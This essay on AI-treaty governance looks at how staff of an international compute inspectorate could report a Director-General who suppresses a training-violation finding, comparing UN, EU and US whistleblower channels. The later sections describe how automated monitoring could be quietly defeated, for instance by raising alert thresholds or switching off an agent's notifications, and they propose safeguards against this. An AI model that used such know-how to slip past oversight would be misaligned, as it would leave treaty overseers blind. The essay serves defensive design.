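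The renewable term makes the problem worse, because a Director-General who wants four more years needs the approval of both members. A single, longer term, like that of the head of OIOS, would avoid this, but the authority could not reappoint a good Director-General.

### An inspector and a missing finding

Suppose a Kenyan engineer works for the CTB on a two-year contract. She monitors a data centre with 1,000 H100 chips on the territory of one Council member. Its operator has permission only to run existing AI models, but the chips are exchanging far more data than that requires, which suggests training. A training run on that many chips could pass the prohibited limit in about 12 days. She records a finding. A week later, it is missing from the file that goes to the other Council member, and a colleague shows her a message from the Director-General promising the host country's ambassador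 to withhold it.

She could use the CTB's confidential channel. If the staff who run it follow the rules, they will send her report to both Council members, and the second country will learn of the training within days. But those staff work for the Director-General, and the host country would also receive the report. The treaty requires the CTB to protect her identity unless disclosure is strictly necessary, but also to withhold nothing from the two powers. It does not specify which duty prevails. Few people knew about the readings, so the host country might identify her even without her name.

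A complaint to the full Council would achieve little, because the host country could block a recall of the Director-General, a formal finding of violation, or a challenge inspection on its territory.

The whistleblower's best route is to go directly to the other Council member. That government can demand an explanation, which the host country must provide within five days. It can also refuse to reappoint the Director-General, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the data centre. This route is fast, but it gives her findings to a rival power that may exaggerate them. The host country would probably call her a spy, and other governments would struggle to judge who was right. She could go to Kenya's government instead, if it had joined the treaty. It could raise the matter and shelter her, but it has no vote.

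When a whistleblower's contract lapses, she has no ethics office to ask for help and no tribunal to hear her case. Any member state must offer her asylum or similar protection, but this would do little to help her get her job back.

With UN-type channels, a CTB employee who accused the Director-General would report to an oversight office whose head the Director-General could not dismiss alone. Its investigators could obtain the message to the ambassador. An ethics office could ask for her contract to continue during the inquiry, the CTB would have to show why it had let her go, and a tribunal could award compensation. The UN rule that gives the executive head the final decision on remedies would have to change, because the executive head is the person she accused.

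The UN's timetable would be too slow to deal with the violation itself. OIOS investigations outside peace operations take an average of 11.4 months, enough time for the data centre in this example to complete nearly 30 training runs at the prohibited limit. The UN's six-month waiting period for reporting outside the organization would allow about 15. The whistleblower could skip the wait if she showed that someone would probably destroy the evidence, but she would have to make that judgement alone. The oversight office would also report to a Council on which the host country could block action.

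With EU-type channels, a staff member would report internally and then go to an outside body with its own powers. EU institutions have 60 days to tell an official how long they need to act on a report. The authority would need a much shorter limit, of a day or two. It would also need an outside body to receive the report, because the draft has no parliament or court of auditors. A standing panel of technical experts from countries outside the Council could fill that role if it had the right to order fresh measurements at any declared site. The CTB can already rerun a data centre's declared work to check whether the operator described it truthfully. The panel could order such a test without first deciding whether the Director-General was corrupt.

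The engineer needs parts of both systems, because the panel could expose the training but not save her job. The authority could accept the jurisdiction of the ILO's Administrative Tribunal, which would be cheaper than creating its own court. But Whelan waited about six years for a ruling there, so the engineer would also need interim protection.

A fast channel carries a serious risk under this treaty because a false report could contribute to a military strike, whereas one at the UN may damage a career or delay a contract. The panel should check the measurements before any government acts on them, although the treaty cannot force a frightened government to wait.

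### Whom other plans expect whistleblowers to expose

Most work on verifying AI agreements treats whistleblowers as a way to catch cheating governments and companies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They concluded that whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably be effective, because these have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim.

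In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also discuss how employees on the inspected side might expose violations, either by reporting them deliberately or by revealing them accidentally in an interview. They suggest anonymous reporting and financial rewards, and note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than discovering them itself.

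An outside tip still has to pass through the inspectorate. If an engineer at a Chinese company reported a secret data centre and a CTB official buried the tip, the official's colleagues might be the only people who could expose both the data centre and the cover-up. A programme for outside informants therefore depends on protecting the inspectorate's own staff.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries from 1978 to 2020. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside their organization, and more than 80 per cent eventually did. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation. The sample contains only well-known cases in which a report succeeded, and most come from the United States, so these percentages cannot predict what would happen at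 an international inspectorate. But other research has also found that whistleblowers tend to move towards reporting outside their organization. An authority with no lawful outside route might therefore see more leaks.

Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty resulting from their report, perhaps 10 to 30 per cent, as US financial regulators do. This could work for reports about a company that trains a model illegally. It would not help the Kenyan engineer, because no fine follows when a Director-General hides a finding. The authority could pay a fixed award instead, but that might attract weak claims. Scher and colleagues worry that governments would see such payments as bribing citizens to betray their countries. This problem would be smaller for reports about the authority itself, because its staff are supposed to serve all its members.

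*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty in which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit developers. An employee of a national institute could often use that country's whistleblower law and courts, while the CTB's own staff might not have that option. The protection would vary by country and would be weakest where the government itself was hiding something.

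Other plans would give the international body more powers that could be abused. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, includes a joint research laboratory called GUARD. Staff there could witness dishonest inspections, or the theft or misuse of advanced AI that the laboratory had built. Under the plan, computing providers and developers would shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. One reader of the launch post suggested giving the shutdown switch to the regulator instead, because a company might hesitate to act against its own interests. That could save time, but employees would then need a safe way to report a regulator who used the switch to punish a company or refused to use it against a friendly one.

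### Reports that contain secrets

A 1998 US law lets employees of intelligence agencies report abuse that involves classified information. An employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The inspector general sends a credible complaint to the agency's head, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of Congress. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee can still contact the committees after notifying the agency's head and following instructions on how to protect the classified information. The committees can read classified material, question officials and influence the agency's budget.

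A complaint in August 2019 exposed the weakness of this procedure. An intelligence employee reported that President Donald Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint credible and urgent. Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, did not forward it within the seven days. Justice Department lawyers had concluded that it fell outside the law because the president's call was not an intelligence activity under Maguire's authority. Atkinson told the committees about the complaint, and they received it in September, after a public dispute. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

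The law also excludes policy disagreements, and employees who suffer retaliation must generally rely on reviews inside the government rather than the courts.

The AI authority could copy the procedure without letting its Director-General decide which reports are forwarded. An inspector general could send a credible report to Council members and the expert panel within 48 hours, with a copy to the Director-General at the same time. The treaty should define what staff can report broadly enough to include a political instruction to change a technical finding, since the lawyers in 2019 avoided the deadline by arguing that the complaint fell outside the definition.

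Each additional reader adds a risk of a leak. At a chemical or nuclear inspectorate, a leak can reveal a trade secret or endanger a witness. At this authority, it could also reveal a way to train powerful AI with far fewer chips. Governments could not undo that disclosure, and it would make the chip limits less effective everywhere.

Most reports could leave such knowledge out. The Kenyan engineer needs to give only the location, dates and network readings, and the panel does not need the operator's code to see that the readings look wrong. Baker and colleagues similarly propose limiting interview questions to a narrow scope that both sides have agreed in advance.

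Some complaints cannot be assessed without the dangerous details. If a reviewer believes that managers approved a forbidden training method, an expert has to examine the method to judge whether the reviewer is right. The expert could do so at the facility, under supervision and with a log of every document opened, as the draft already lets CTB staff examine training data. That would be slower than sending a file, and the host country could delay the expert's visa. A government that often delayed visas should lose the right to choose which experts come.

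The draft allows anonymous reporting, which would protect staff. But investigators cannot easily ask an anonymous source follow-up questions, and a foreign intelligence service could use the channel to plant a false report. Alternatively, the inspector general could know the employee's identity and keep it from everyone else, including the Council. This would break the rule that the two powers receive everything, so the treaty would need an explicit exception.

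### Two governments with a veto

An investigation of the Director-General should not need the consent of both Council members. The treaty could let either member, or the inspector general, open one. During the investigation, a deputy would make decisions about the disputed finding. This would avoid what happened at the International Criminal Court, where Khan kept authority over potential witnesses for the first six months of the investigation into him.

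A Council member that can request investigations could use them to punish an honest Director-General. For example, a government whose training run the CTB had paused might file repeated complaints. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, and a similar limit could apply to investigations that a Council member requests. The inspector general could also reject a repeated complaint that contained no new evidence. Neither limit should apply to staff, because each may know different facts about the same case.

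If both members must agree on who becomes inspector general, either can keep the post empty by refusing. The expert panel could name an acting inspector general if the members haven't agreed after 60 days. That person might have little support from the Council, but investigations could continue.

These measures depend on the two powers disagreeing, but the powers might instead cooperate to hide something. Suppose both run secret military projects above the computing limit, and each knows about the other's. Neither wants the projects exposed, because smaller countries might then leave the treaty. The draft's best safeguard would fail, since only the two violators would receive the unfiltered information. An employee could still report to any other member state, but that state would have no right to see the evidence and no vote on the response.

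The two powers would probably dislike the expert panel most in this situation, where it would be most valuable. They may refuse to let experts from smaller countries read files about their military computing. As a compromise, the panel could tell all treaty members that a serious complaint remained unresolved, without revealing its contents. The draft requires a conference of all members every three years, which is too infrequent for such a warning, so the panel should be able to call a special session. False alarms would weaken confidence in the treaty, so most of the panel's members should have to support calling a session.

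### Fewer human witnesses

Under the draft, the CTB can monitor data centres with inspectors, cameras, power and heat measurements, and devices on the chips. At the most sensitive sites, which would include military and intelligence facilities, it may rely more on automated methods and give foreign inspectors less access. Governments would have the strongest reasons to hide something at these sites, and the fewest outsiders would be there to notice.

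Scher and colleagues expect that even a secret government project would involve many people, any of whom might report it. The same reasoning applies inside the authority, but less strongly if its work is automated. A manager who wants to hide a finding that ten inspectors have discussed has to silence or deceive all ten. If software collects the readings and flags the important ones, one engineer could raise the alert threshold, and perhaps nobody else would know there had been a finding.

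Automated monitoring can also help a whistleblower. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA collects more than a million pieces of encrypted data from over 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors. An employee who can point to an original recording does not have to rely on memory, and a manager cannot dismiss the report as a personal grudge. The recording helps only if it survives and someone outside the manager's control has a copy.

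The devices could therefore send sealed copies of their readings to the CTB, both Council members and the expert panel at the same time. Comparing the copies would reveal any later change to one of them. More copies would give hackers more places to attack, so most of the stored data should be encrypted, with the keys divided among several holders. Investigators would then, however, need more time to open a file in an emergency.

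The authority could also require two people from different countries to approve every change to the alert settings and every decision to close an alert. At least two people would then know about each decision and could report it. Inspectors could visit a random sample of sites where the software had found nothing, which might reveal faults and tampering. Both measures would cost money and slow the work, and some governments would object to the visits.

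AI systems may eventually do some of the monitoring. Scher and Thiergart discuss an AI system that both sides trust to evaluate models without revealing their secrets. *Treaty-Following AI*, on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that carry out their users' instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. Such an agent might refuse the Director-General's order to delete the engineer's finding. But refusal alone would not alert anyone, and the Director-General could ask a person or a different system to delete the finding.

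The designers could make the agent notify the inspector general whenever it refused an order. It would then also report legitimate orders that it had misunderstood, and too many such reports could cause the inspector general to miss a genuine one. Whoever maintained the agent could switch the notifications off, so the two-person rule would have to apply to its settings as well.
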